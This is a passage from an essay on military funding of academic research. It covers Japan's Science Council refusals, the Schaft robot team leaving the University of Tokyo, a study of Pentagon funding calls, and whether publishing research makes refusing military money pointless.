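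A teacher writing for IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, used to be uneasy about graduates going into the defence industry, but now thinks it would be better if more of the conscientious ones did. This is Arkin's argument applied to employees. It has the same weakness, because a junior engineer has even less influence on a weapons programme than a professor with a grant.

Kuipers's example has become riskier to follow because the Trump administration has cut civilian research funding at many universities. An essay in Jewish Currents (2025) complains that scientists have responded by advertising their contributions to American military power, even when civilian agencies funded their work.

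### Japan's scientists and the defence ministry

Japan has the longest record of refusal by a whole scientific community. Kimoto recounts that during the Second World War its scientists worked on poison gas, biological weapons, human experiments, death rays and an atomic bomb. The Science Council of Japan, founded in 1949 to represent the country's researchers, declared in 1950 that they would never take part in research for the purpose of war. The council issued another statement in 1967, after it emerged that the US Army had helped to pay for a physics conference in Japan. *Academic Research for Defense* (Nishiyama, 2021) compares the two statements. The later one rejects research for "military purposes", which is broader because it also covers weapons intended only for defence.

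The defence ministry tested this position in 2015 with a grant scheme for basic research on advanced civilian technology. Its budget rose from ¥300 million in the first year to ¥600 million in 2016 and ¥11 billion in 2017 (The Japan Times, 2017). The ministry designed the rules to reassure academics, and Carnegie Mellon would have no difficulty accepting them. The ministry does not restrict publication, give researchers secrets or classify their results, and it tells its programme officers not to interfere.

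The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security*, published on 24 March 2017, reaffirmed the council's positions of 1950 and 1967. The council objected that the defence ministry chooses projects with future equipment in mind and oversees their progress, so the government could steer the research even if every result appeared in a journal. It asked universities to review such proposals for themselves.

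The council speaks for some 840,000 researchers, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Grand débat autour de la recherche à des fins militaires*, but it can't forbid them anything, so each university decides for itself. Many told their staff not to apply. University applications fell after the first year and stayed low for several more, but have risen again in the 2020s. Companies and public research institutes were freer to take the money throughout, so the statement had more effect on who did the ministry's research than on whether it got done.

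A university that refuses military money can lose researchers. Yuto Nakanishi and Junichi Urata were building humanoid robots at the University of Tokyo, which does not allow military research, when DARPA announced its disaster-robot contest in 2012. The contest was for rescue robots, but a military agency was funding it, so the two left the university and founded a company, Schaft. It entered with DARPA's support and scored highest in the 2013 trials. Google had bought Schaft by then and later withdrew it from the contest. The university kept its rule but lost the team and a robot that drew heavily on its laboratory's work.

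A rule based on purpose might have let them stay. But DARPA's purposes are military by law, so a university that wanted to be sure of avoiding them had to refuse its money.

### Whether basic research is different

Many researchers who would not build a weapon think basic research is acceptable whoever pays. Widder and colleagues set out to test this idea. They started with 46,175 funding calls that the American government had published online, 9,292 of them from the Pentagon. They kept only the PDF files, which left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023. That was too many to read closely, so they used three software tools to choose. One searched the text. Another found programmes that repeat each year by grouping calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, such as the year. The third sorted passages into 40 topics according to which words tend to occur together.

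They then read selected documents themselves, focusing on three recurring programmes that the Pentagon labels basic research. One is a fellowship for university professors. In 2016 its neuroscience topic included connecting brains to machines to help soldiers recover from brain injuries, but by 2024 the stated aim was to integrate soldiers with artificial intelligence. The fellowship's goals also include training students "for the defense workforce". An Army call for basic research on networks of battlefield devices offered extra money for applied work on the same subject, which is the second step of Kuipers's slope.

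The study also describes a pattern that its three researchers call "one small problem", in which a funding call praises a technique, then notes that it fails under realistic conditions, which turn out to be military. A 2021 call praised machine learning's success at games such as chess but questioned whether it would work on practical problems. A 2020 call cited "the success of autonomous cars on US roads" as a reason to pay for research on machine learning that an enemy can't fool. Widder and colleagues object that no such car had got beyond trials, though Waymo opened its taxi service to the public that same year. DARPA's contests had helped create the industry that the Pentagon was now using to justify further research.

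Other evidence in the study suggests that the military follows researchers as much as it leads them. Techniques appeared in the Pentagon's calls for proposals shortly after they became prominent in universities. In its 2017 and 2018 calls, the Pentagon criticised deep learning, the use of large neural networks, for "crippling fragility", and in several it refused proposals based on it. Within about three years, after most of the field had adopted deep learning, it was central to the Pentagon's programmes.

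Widder and colleagues state several limits of their method. A funding call describes what an agency hopes to buy, and only contracts and papers would show what it got. The researchers chose documents for close reading because of their content, so the examples can't show how common such wording is. They also say that they oppose American militarism, and in their acknowledgements they credit Carnegie Mellon's enthusiasm for the military with inspiring the study. One of them notes that military funding partly supports his own work.

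A researcher may also add a sentence about the battlefield to a proposal and then do the work she had already planned. Kuipers described this as the first stage, in which researchers do the "same research" but describe it in different language. The calls for proposals are good evidence that the Pentagon asks for such sentences. There is still little evidence, beyond testimony like his, about whether researchers later change their work to match over the course of their careers.

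### Published results are open to everyone

The usual objection to refusing military money is that it makes little difference, because armies can use published research anyway. A scientist interviewed for Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* said that most of his colleagues would not work directly on weapons, but that once they publish, "the military can take whatever it wants". Bryson made the same point about software, since she puts all her code online and does not know who uses it. A colleague angrily told her that this was why her own research was on the evolution of language, which nobody could use for good or ill. But Bryson based her proposal to the Air Force on research she had done into the same subject.

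The same difficulty arises in robotics. In KCUR's report, the security analyst Peter Singer describes a researcher who had a Navy contract for a robot that played baseball, and who said he had nothing to do with war. To catch a fly ball, a robot has to estimate the ball's path from a few sightings, correct the estimate with each new one and move to where the ball will be. A missile interceptor has to do the same. The Navy could still have read the resulting paper if the National Science Foundation had paid for the robot instead.

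Refusing a grant can't keep a published result from an army, and Potter admits that the Pentagon might borrow from his. Refusing can affect which research gets done, because the Navy's money made it more likely that somebody would work on interception instead of, say, lifting patients out of bed. It also affects who gets the credit. Potter doesn't want the military to get any for his achievements, and Bretl and colleagues warn that a funder can use respected scientists' names to make its other activities look respectable.

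The freedom to publish, which Carnegie Mellon's policy and the Japanese ministry's rules both guarantee, also lets civilian companies use military research as easily as armies use civilian research. Anyone can use the A* algorithm, which three researchers published in 1968 while working on a reconnaissance contract. A pacifist who programs a delivery robot with A* is using research DARPA funded, and has no practical way to refuse it.
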